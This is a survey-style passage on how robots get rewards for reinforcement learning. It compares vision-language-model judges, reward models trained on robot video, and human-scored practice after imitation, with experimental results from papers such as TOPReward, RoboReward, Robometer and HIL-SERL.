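GVL worked well with Gemini but badly with open models that anyone can download. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understood the videos and were just bad at producing numbers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. TOPReward reads one of those probabilities and ignores the text. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward at time t is

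r = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

If the probability rises from 1% to 50% to 90% as a drawer opens, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7 to −0.1.

This made a large difference for open models. The table shows the average VOC on 33 robot datasets.

| Model | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

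Gemini did worse with TOPReward, possibly because the Gemini interface forces every prompt into a chat format. That format also lowered the scores of open models. Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, scored 0.84 on the same recordings, slightly below the best open model in the table, which had no such training.

VOC is a weak test here, because TOPReward shows the frames in order and a reward that only measured elapsed time would score a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues therefore paired videos of completed tasks with instructions for other tasks. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a probability of about 19% to 0.6%, so the reward does depend on the instruction. They also tried using the probability of the whole instruction, much as Lubana and colleagues had proposed, but it worked less well. They attribute this to words like "apple" in an instruction to peel an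 apple, which become likely as soon as an apple appears, whether or not anyone peels it.

In tests on a real robot arm, TOPReward weighted the actions in 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks. The resulting policies did better than plain imitation on all six. For example, the score for picking up a cube rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. If the weights made no difference, all six tasks would improve only about one time in 64. But like the robot experiments with GVL, this experiment relied on human demonstrations. It shows that a VLM can pick out the useful parts of good recordings, which is easier than teaching a robot that starts with random movements.

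### When the prompt becomes the reward function

One objection is that the prompt becomes a new hand-written reward. In RL-VLM-F, the goal for the sweeping task was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which is close to a reward formula in words. The goal for the water task was to get the container as close as possible to a target without too much spilling. People chose these words, just as they chose the weights in the walking reward. Rocamonde and colleagues also warn that a reward will be wrong if the description leaves out something the person cares about, and that this becomes more likely as tasks get more complex.

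*From Demonstrations to Rewards* makes the same objection. In its experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B, given a plain prompt, judged at every step whether a simulated arm had put a nut on a peg. The policy learned to collect plenty of reward without ever completing the task. The paper's solution, Demo2Reward, has a second VLM rewrite the prompt using 3 to 10 demonstrations.

A person first marks the steps of each demonstration at which the task is complete. The system then cuts every demonstration into clips that begin at the start and end at different moments. Most of these clips stop before the task is finished, so successful demonstrations also provide examples of incomplete attempts. The first VLM judges every clip. The second receives the current instruction, the error rates and five clips that the first one got wrong, and writes a new instruction. The system keeps it if it improves

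score = (share of incomplete clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of complete clips judged correctly)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising every success. For placing a can, the score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that always produced the answer "no" would score exactly 1, better than the original prompt, so the researchers ran the search ten times from different starting points, with 100 rewrites each, to avoid getting stuck on such an instruction.

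| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes recognised before | Successes recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

These figures come from the same demonstrations that the system used to choose the prompts, so they don't guarantee zero false positives on a policy's own attempts. The policies also improved, which is better evidence. Across four Meta-World tasks, the new prompts raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones, and the policy for pushing a mug under a coffee machine did almost as well as one trained on the ground-truth reward. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the new prompt led to a success rate 20% higher than the old one after about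 100 attempts, again close to the result with the ground-truth reward. Missing many successes seems less harmful than rewarding failures, because a missed success only slows learning, while a false positive teaches the wrong behaviour.

Demo2Reward answers the objection only in part. It saves people from writing the prompt, but it brings back the need for demonstrations, which somebody has to label. The prompts can also pick up on details that merely coincide with success. The one for the coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout, but after a change in lighting or camera position, the dot might no longer coincide with success. One prompt for closing a box with its cover doesn't mention the cover and has the VLM check whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table. Policies trained with alternative prompts like this one still reached similar success rates,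 perhaps because the VLM mistook the cover for the box, but a person reading that prompt would misunderstand what it rewards. The same ambiguity occurs in inverse reinforcement learning, where several rewards can fit the same few recordings.

### Learning from the model's reward alone

The strongest claim for VLM judges is that a robot can learn a new task from scratch with no other source of reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. Each policy began with random movements and received only camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings, with no demonstrations and no signal that it had succeeded.

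With GPT-5 as the judge, policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 of the 40 tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on 5. This is an achievement for models that nobody had adapted to the job, but they are far from being able to teach an arbitrary task. Stronger general models have since replaced both, and these numbers don't show how well the newer ones would do.

The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, reached the same level on 24 tasks. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100, which becomes the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on explanations and progress scores for about 41,000 robot videos, so SOLE-R1 isn't an off-the-shelf model. But its training didn't include the test tasks or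 some of the robots used in the test.

Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand to see what kind of mistake each model made when it failed.

| Main mistake | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the camera view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
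| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general models' most common error was mistaking a failure for a success, for instance by treating a gripper near an object as if it were holding it. Policies learned to produce images that led to this error. SOLE-R1 more often missed real progress, so the policies that failed when trained with it tended to get too little reward to learn from.

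Two further experiments suggest where the improvement came from. Without the written explanations, the progress scores became flatter and noisier, which gave the policies less to learn from. The researchers had made many of the training videos by adding random movements to successful simulated demonstrations, to teach the model what real failures look like. Without those videos, the policies hacked the reward far more often.

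## The case for training a reward model on robot video

SOLE-R1 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro partly because its training included videos of robots failing. The training data of a general VLM probably contains few videos of failures such as a gripper slipping off a handle. Supporters of trained reward models want to fill this gap by training a VLM further on scored videos of many different robots, producing a single model that everyone can reuse for any task. Someone with a new task still supplies only an instruction and a video of the attempt.

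### Making failures out of successes

Scored videos of robots failing are hard to find, because most robot datasets exist to train policies by imitation and so consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot, is one example. A reward model trained only on successes can get every training example right by giving every video the top score.

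Researchers therefore turn existing successes into failures. Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot opening the middle drawer.

| Change | Instruction | Frames shown | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open the middle drawer | 1 to 10 | Rises to 100% |
| Swap the instruction | Open the top drawer | 1 to 10 | Low throughout |
| Cut the video short | Open the middle drawer | 1 to 4 | Stops at about 40% |
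| Rewind the video | Open the middle drawer | 1 to 7, then 6, 5, 4 | Rises to 70%, then falls to 40% |

Swapping the instruction leaves the images exactly as they were, so the model can get the score right only by using the words.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced rewound videos. If a video shows a robot gripping a cup and then runs backwards, the robot appears to drop the cup. The reward model receives the instruction and the video so far, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and a target. In an ordinary video of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the target is zero. If the video plays forwards to frame i and then backwards, the target at the t-th rewound frame is (i − t)/T.

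In the last row of the table, the targets for the rewound frames are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A model that used only elapsed time would output 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, for a total squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56. The same model would have zero error on the ordinary video.

Zhang and colleagues gave the model only the first frame's position, to make it harder for the model to count frames. Giving it every frame's position made its scores follow successful videos of new tasks more closely (a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79), but made it worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (0.71 instead of 0.82). Leaving out the rewound videos lowered the ranking figure to 0.56. The attempts came from policies at various points in their training in simulation, so the artificial failures in the rewound videos helped the model judge failures that nobody had staged.

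A rewound video can show something physically impossible, such as poured water rising back into the jug. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because a robot will never produce such a video. But in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that implausible failures may introduce flaws that a policy can exploit. For instance, a model might learn to lower its score when objects move backwards but fail to lower it when a drawer jams. Rewinding also can't show the robot opening the wrong drawer.

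### RoboReward's five grades

Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by swapping instructions and cutting videos short. Before building the dataset, they tested which kind of score a reward model should learn. In three simulated tasks, they trained a VLM to predict success or failure, progress from 0 to 1, or progress in five grades, and then trained policies on its predictions. With either kind of progress score, the policies learned almost as quickly as with the simulator's own success signal. Policies trained on the predicted success labels did significantly worse, likely because misjudging success makes the whole reward wrong, while an error of one grade changes only a small part of it. Lee and colleagues chose the five grades because people can assign them more consistently than a continuous score.

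The grade depends only on how the attempt ends. A 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet. A 4 means only one minor requirement is unmet, for example if the robot puts an object in the right place but doesn't keep it on its cloth.

Lee and colleagues took videos of up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in their Open X-Embodiment selection and gave each one a 5. They added RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies that people had scored from 0 to 100, and converted those scores to grades. RoboArena supplied natural failures, but all from one robot platform.

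To make more failures from the demonstrations, they used other models:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, what the robot does and how the video ends.
2. GPT-5 mini plans new instructions for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes the instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the grades against the definitions and rejects inconsistent sets, which Qwen3 then has to rewrite.

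A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a score of 1 when it is paired with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove." It gets partial credit when the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. GPT-5 mini also checked the grades of the shortened videos.

This process is too slow to run while a robot is training, so Lee and colleagues used it to produce training data for a model that gives a grade in one step. They used 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for choosing the best version of the model, and 2,831 for the final test, with no task description appearing in more than one group. They trained the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, leaving the part that processes images unchanged.

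They measure the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. The table shows the smaller model's error after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Error on all data | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Demonstrations and RoboArena, no artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
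| With swapped instructions, no shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse overall. It had presumably learned to give videos from most robots a 5. On RoboArena, the artificial failures made almost no difference, because the training data already included natural failures from the same platform.

These results are weaker evidence for training on artificial failures than they appear. About two-thirds of the test videos come from Open X-Embodiment, and their failures were created artificially in the same ways as those in the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much this training helps with natural failures by an unfamiliar robot. ReWiND's simulated test is better evidence on that point.

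### The January 2026 ranking

Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on their test, including their own. These were the results for seven of them in January 2026.

| Rank | Model | Error on all data | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
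| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, no further training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

A small open model came first, ahead of much larger commercial ones. But its lead over GPT-5 mini was narrow, and GPT-5 mini had helped to write and check the artificial failures. That involvement may also explain why GPT-5 mini beat the full GPT-5. A person reviewed every test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while deciding whether to accept the grade.

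RoboArena is a better test in this respect because its scores originally came from people. RoboReward 8B's lead over GPT-5 mini is larger there, although it had the advantage of training on other RoboArena attempts. However, the training reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's error less on RoboArena (by 0.079) than on all data (by 0.227).

Training a model on robot data doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate at judging robots. Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on such data partly to estimate progress, but it ranked eleventh. RoboReward 8B's accuracy varied across datasets, with an error of 1.394 on one of two-armed robots handling towels.

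### Learning from failures nobody has scored

Robot laboratories produce many failed attempts, but someone has to score them before a model like RoboReward can learn from them. Scoring each frame is harder than scoring a whole attempt. Suppose a robot pulls a drawer halfway out, loses the handle and knocks the drawer shut. Labelling each frame by elapsed time would put the last frame at 100% progress even though the drawer is closed, so a person would have to mark the rise and fall in progress by hand.

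It is much easier to say that a successful attempt at a task is better than a failed one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built the reward model in *Robometer* around such comparisons. They trained it on more than a million videos of 21 types of robot, along with some videos of people.

Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and takes one or two videos as input. Liang and colleagues inserted a marker after each frame of the first video. Two small networks read the model's internal state at each marker and output a progress score and the probability that the task is complete. Each marker has access only to the current and earlier frames, so the model can score an attempt before it ends. A final marker, with access to both videos, feeds a third small network that outputs which video is better. In training, both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length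 as a clue.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss has the same form as in RL-VLM-F:

L_pref = −log P(the better video)

where P is the probability the model gives to the correct choice.

For progress, the model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and gives each a probability. The loss is

L_prog = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ qₜᵢ log pₜᵢ

where pₜᵢ is the model's probability for bin i at frame t, and qₜᵢ is the target. In a demonstration, progress at frame 3 of 8 is 3/8 = 0.375. If the nearest bins have their centres at 0.35 and 0.45, the target is 75% for the first and 25% for the second. The model's progress score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by its probabilities.

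The success loss is

L_succ = −Σₜ wₜ log P(correct label at frame t)

where the label is "complete" for the last frame of a demonstration and "not complete" for the others. The weights wₜ make up for the small number of complete frames. Without them, a model that never reported success would be right on seven frames out of eight.

A video of a failed attempt that nobody has scored has no progress targets, but it can still contribute to the preference loss. The training program pairs it with a successful attempt at the same instruction and marks the success as better, so nobody has to watch either video. Other pairs match videos of different tasks, or a demonstration with a rewound version of itself.

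In RL-VLM-F, the comparisons directly determined the reward. Robometer has a separate output for comparisons, so the preference loss doesn't force the better video to have the higher progress score. The comparisons affect the progress score only because all three outputs share the same network. Liang and colleagues tested whether this indirect effect is enough by training versions of the model with and without comparisons and failed attempts.

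| Training | Correlation with time, real robots | Ranking, real robots | Ranking, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The ranking columns show how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. A value of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means right and wrong pairs are equally common. If there are no ties, 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The real-robot videos came from scenes outside the training data.

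Comparisons helped even when all the recordings were successful, and adding failed attempts helped further. The correlation with time barely changed, which confirms that it is a weak test, since a model can track progress in successful videos almost perfectly and still rank failures badly.

Comparisons also make some untidy demonstrations usable. Operators often keep recording after finishing the task, which makes the progress labels wrong. Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each source to estimate when the task ended. Where the endings varied too much, they used the recordings only for comparisons.

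Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Large Reward Models* how much a model can learn from the order of frames in demonstrations alone. They trained three separate versions of Qwen3-VL 8B, one to compare two frames, one to estimate progress and one to recognise completion. The average error in the progress estimates fell from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy at recognising completion rose only from 69.2% to 69.4%. In their experiments, adding the three scores produced a worse policy than using any one of them.

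### When time is a poor measure of progress

Most of these models treat elapsed time in a demonstration as progress. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that this produces inconsistent progress labels for folding a T-shirt. Flattening a crumpled shirt can take a few movements or many, so the same flat shirt could receive a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

They had people mark where each stage of the task began and ended. The label for a frame is then

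y = P + ατ

where P is the average share of the recording that the earlier stages take up, α is the average share for the current stage, and τ runs from 0 to 1 during that stage. Suppose flattening takes 40% of an average recording and the first fold takes 20%. A flat shirt then gets 0.4 in every recording, and a shirt halfway through the first fold gets 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

SARM uses one network to identify the stage of a task and another to estimate progress within that stage. It correctly classified the outcome of 35 of 36 robot attempts, compared with 27 for a model that used ReWiND's method.

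The drawback is that people have to define and mark the stages of every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces these task-specific stages with 21 basic movements, such as pulling and pouring, that recur in many tasks. These movements account for more than 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks. A network that recognises them can therefore identify stages in a new task without new stage labels.

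Even with stages, the model needs a longer memory for some tasks. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* gives the example of a robot putting away several objects. Picking up the second looks much like picking up the first, so a model that sees only the last few seconds may give both the same score. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may miss a weak grip until the object falls.

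### Demonstrations that somebody else recorded

Trained reward models learn largely from demonstrations, although they are often presented as an alternative to them. About 846,000 of Robometer's 1.06 million training videos, or 80%, come from collections that Liang and colleagues class as expert demonstrations. Another 140,000 come from collections with mixed results, and 102,000 of those are simulated. Natural failures on real robots are therefore a small part of the data.

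Training a reward model on robot video differs from learning from demonstrations partly in who recorded the demonstrations and when. This difference still matters to someone with a new task, because other people have already recorded the videos, often for another purpose. Training the reward model requires only these videos and their instructions, not the commands that moved the robot, so it can also use videos of different robots and of people cooking.

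The better the reward model works in a new setting, the less the user has to record there. The phrase "without new demonstrations" in ReWiND's full title is true of each new task but not of a new robot or workplace. ReWiND starts with about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the same setting. When Zhang and colleagues removed these demonstrations and kept only the Open X-Embodiment data, the model's score for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. During practice on a new task, a person also had to tell the robot when it had succeeded.

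Robometer's much larger dataset reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. On RoboFAC, a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's ranking score was 0.44 without further training and 0.79 after light fine-tuning on it. Qwen3-VL reached 0.07 after the same fine-tuning, so Robometer's general robot training was still valuable.

*SARM2* more strongly challenges the idea of one model for every task. On five common tasks, such as picking up objects and folding cloth, the errors of Robometer and TOPReward were four to six times as large as SARM2's, mainly because they overestimated progress. This was partly because SARM2 had trained on those tasks. But even after fine-tuning on the same tasks, Robometer did worse than every model trained on them from scratch, although it was about 20 times as large as SARM2. SARM2 also needed some local data. People labeled about 100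 of a policy's own attempts before SARM2 was used to improve that policy without further supervision.

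## Which source of reward produces the best robot behaviour

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy. But a policy's success rate also depends on the initial policy, the training algorithm and, if it was trained in simulation, the simulator. The champion-beating drones had good reward formulas, but also fast simulators that modelled their flight well. To measure what the reward contributes, researchers have to change only the reward, which few experiments on real robots have done.

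### One arm, three judges

Lee and colleagues compared three sources of reward: a person, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each time, they started from the same policy, which had learned many tasks by imitation, and trained it on two tasks in unfamiliar settings, putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. The policy practised on a real arm for 6,000 steps per task, with the person or one of the models scoring each attempt.

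The training algorithm, DSRL, was the same each time. The starting policy turns random numbers into movements, and DSRL learns which numbers lead to high rewards while leaving the policy unchanged. DSRL therefore mostly selects the best behaviour the policy can already produce.

| Judge during training | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
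| Person | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the ranges, which are rough 95% confidence intervals, are wide. Practice with human scores clearly helped on both tasks. The advantage of human scores over RoboReward is less certain, because two equally good policies would differ by at least five successes out of 20 about one time in five. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is better established, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about one time in 70 for the monkey and one in 20 for the drawer.

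The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. They describe how well a particular trained policy performs, and a second run with the same judge might have produced a better or worse one. The person also gave only 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, while the models graded progress from 1 to 5. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, learned rewards worked better when they gave partial credit, so a person who graded progress might have done better still.

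Gemini's scoring mistakes help explain its result. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and to another that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel. If a policy already gets full marks for holding the monkey over the towel, letting go cannot raise its score.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies in simulation with reward models of varying accuracy. Across three tasks, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the final policy's success rate. This is strong evidence that more accurate reward models produce better policies, at least when the starting policy and algorithm stay the same.

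### Robometer against other rewards

Liang and colleagues used DSRL to compare Robometer with the smaller version of RoboReward. They started from π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence. On a one-stage task, Robometer raised π0's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

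In these experiments, the reward model also determined when an attempt was complete and when to move on to the next stage. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. This rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it.

Liang and colleagues report an overall 2.5-fold advantage, which is the average of the two tasks' ratios, about 1.5 and 3.5. The ratio of the average success rates, 77.5% and 37.5%, is 2.1. Each result again comes from only 20 trials. The difference on the one-stage task, 17 successes against 11, could be due to chance, but the difference on the two-stage task, 14 against 4, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

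Robometer also did well in offline RL, where a policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The recordings mixed expert and clumsy demonstrations of two tasks on an SO-101 arm, a type of robot that was not in Robometer's training data. Policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and a sparse success reward.

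Part of the advantage may come from the discount factor. Liang and colleagues tried 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 with every reward, and Robometer worked best at 0.90. A discount factor that low shrinks a sparse reward almost to zero, while a progress score still gives the policy something to learn from at every step. With a progress score, the low discount factor helps because estimates of the near future are less noisy than estimates of the distant future.

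The largest advantage, 4.5-fold, came without RL. Robometer searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for the 100 clips that best matched an instruction, and the researchers trained π0.5 to imitate them. The tasks were stirring a pot and opening a red drawer. Other search methods also found many clips of the right task, but more of those clips showed failed or clumsy attempts. A reward model can therefore improve a policy by filtering the recordings the policy learns from. Wu and colleagues similarly gave more weight to demonstrated actions that their model associated with progress, and improved on ordinary imitation in all four of their real-robot tasks.

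None of these Robometer comparisons included human scores or a carefully shaped formula. They show that Robometer beats other automatic judges, but not how close it comes to the best available reward.

### Learned judges against formulas

Almost all direct comparisons between learned rewards and rewards computed from exact measurements come from simulation. In simulation, RL-VLM-F mostly matched the ground-truth reward, and the reward code Eureka generated matched or beat most of the human-written rewards.

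Liang and colleagues tested a version of Robometer on two simulated tasks that it hadn't been trained on. Policies learned two to four times as efficiently with its dense rewards as with the simulator's sparse success signal. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the sparse reward eventually leads to almost 100% success, so the difference was in how fast the policies learned. On a real robot, slower learning can mean a worse policy, because practice usually stops after a few hours.

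This result is weak evidence about how well a dense formula would work after an engineer had spent weeks tuning it, because a sparse reward is the weakest kind of formula to learn from. On a real robot, the engineer would also need a way to measure the formula's inputs, which was the problem with Singh and colleagues' formula for draping a cloth.

The ranking of visual rewards is still changing as new methods appear. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) compared several on 12 Meta-World tasks, training policies from scratch without any reward from the simulator. Its own method, VLMeg, uses a VLM to detect success rather than estimate progress, and adds guidance from a video-generation model trained on three to five successful recordings. VLMeg generally did better than the other VLM rewards. On a real arm, policies learned faster with VLMeg than with RoboReward and needed fewer human interventions,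 but VLMeg took more computation.

This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that policies learn better from progress scores than from learned success labels. But VLMeg combines success labels with a video model that guides the policy before it succeeds, so the best type of score may depend on what other guidance the policy gets.

### Practice on top of imitation

The best results in real-world manipulation usually come from combining demonstrations with a reward. A policy first learns the task by imitation, then practises it with RL. The practice is worthwhile only if it improves the policy more than the same effort spent on more demonstrations or corrections would.

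Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a robot learning system called HIL-SERL. For most tasks, the reward came from an image classifier that gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An operator typically took about five minutes to collect roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples to train the classifier. The operator also recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and took control during training when the robot needed help, which happened less often as the robot improved.

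For most tasks, the imitation policy trained on the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of corrections. It learned to copy the corrections, while HIL-SERL used them as experience for reinforcement learning.

| Task | Imitation success | HIL-SERL success | Imitation time | HIL-SERL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clip a cable in place | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
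| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Nearly all the results come from 100 trials per task, which makes them much more precise than the RoboReward results. A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials probably fails less than 3% of the time. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot, but the timing belt task took six.

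This is strong evidence for RL over imitation on short tasks that need precision. But the reward wasn't enough on its own, as HIL-SERL never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested without demonstrations or corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at assembling a car dashboard.

The algorithm mattered as well. Three other RL methods, each with 200 demonstrations, reached 0%, 8% and 75% on the memory card task. They presumably had the same reward available, so most of the variation must have come from how they used that reward and the human data.

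### RECAP

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to longer tasks and a much larger policy. Its method, RECAP, improves one of Physical Intelligence's general-purpose models. People judge the quality of each attempt, and the researchers combine these judgements into a label of success or failure. A simple formula then gives a reward of −1 for every step before the end, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one.

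A second network, called the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. Suppose it estimates that the robot needs another 100 steps to finish. After 10 more steps, it estimates that 80 remain. The robot has done better than expected, and its advantage over those steps is

−10 − 80 − (−100) = 10

If the new estimate were 95 steps, the advantage would be −5. RECAP marks each action in the data as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action with the mark as an extra input, and it receives the positive mark when it carries out a task. π0.7 uses its quality labels in a similar way.

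RECAP starts from a policy already trained on demonstrations. It more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every main task except the varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Operators corrected the robot during some of this practice, so part of the gain came from new human examples. Two experiments were run without corrections. In one, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. In the other, the policy had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

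Amin and colleagues also tried two standard RL methods on the same recordings. Both did much worse than RECAP and struggled to improve on the starting policy. As with HIL-SERL, a good source of reward didn't help much without a suitable algorithm.

The rewards seem to explain why RECAP and HIL-SERL both became faster. RECAP subtracts a point for every step, and HIL-SERL gives less weight to later successes. Ordinary imitation doesn't reward speed, so it tends to copy the operator's pauses as well as the useful movements.

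### Successors in 2026

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, greatly reduced the computation needed for this kind of practice by leaving the large policy unchanged. They compress its internal information about the current situation into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A small network uses the token to adjust the movements the large policy proposes, and training penalises adjustments that are too large. The reward is a person's judgement of success or failure at the end of each attempt.

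The four tasks were installing a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. On a difficult screw insertion, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The robot became up to three times as fast on the hardest part of a task, and on some tasks it was faster than a person steering it. Training took a few minutes to a few hours.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a policy with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen. The training rewards actions whose predicted results match the policy's visual plan. Across four real-robot tasks, average success rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after RL, compared with 61.4% for π0.5. Because π0.5 is a different model, the comparison with the imitation-trained policy is more useful. It shows that RL can improve on imitation without a person scoring the attempts.

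### Practising in a simulator

Researchers also disagree about where robots should practise, which affects the rewards they can use. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that the winning approach will be large-scale imitation followed by RL in simulation. The argument is based on the history of language models. Developers first trained them to imitate huge amounts of text, then improved the quality of the text, and finally added RL on problems whose answers a computer could score. Vedder credits this last stage with making the models much more reliable at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

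According to Vedder, robot learning is still in the imitation stages. GPT-6 Astra, for example, trained on first-person videos of people and recordings of teleoperated robots, and can control robots on basic tasks without further training. But robot policies remain unreliable, and Vedder doesn't think people can keep correcting them by hand on every new task. The proposed solution is to build conventional simulations from real situations, have the policy practise in them, and then return it to the real robot.

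The simplest way to fit a simulator to reality is to adjust its physical settings until it reproduces recorded movements. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* writes this as choosing the settings e that minimise

Σₜ | xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ, e) |²

where xₜ is the recorded state at time t, uₜ is the robot's command and f is the simulator's prediction of the next state. Suppose a real box slides 10 centimetres after a push. With one friction setting the simulator predicts 12 centimetres, and with another it predicts 9.5. The squared errors are 4 and 0.25, so the second setting is better.

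If Vedder is right, rewards written as code, whether by engineers or language models, would have a large advantage, because they work best in simulation.

Some recent evidence supports part of this view. *VLA-Precision* (2026) describes an earlier system, RL-Co, that combined RL in simulation with real demonstrations and raised real-world success by 24% in one case and 20% in another. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) presents a way to generate simulated environments that match the look and physical behaviour of real ones. The company has a commercial interest in this approach, but cheaper simulations would remove one of the main obstacles to it.

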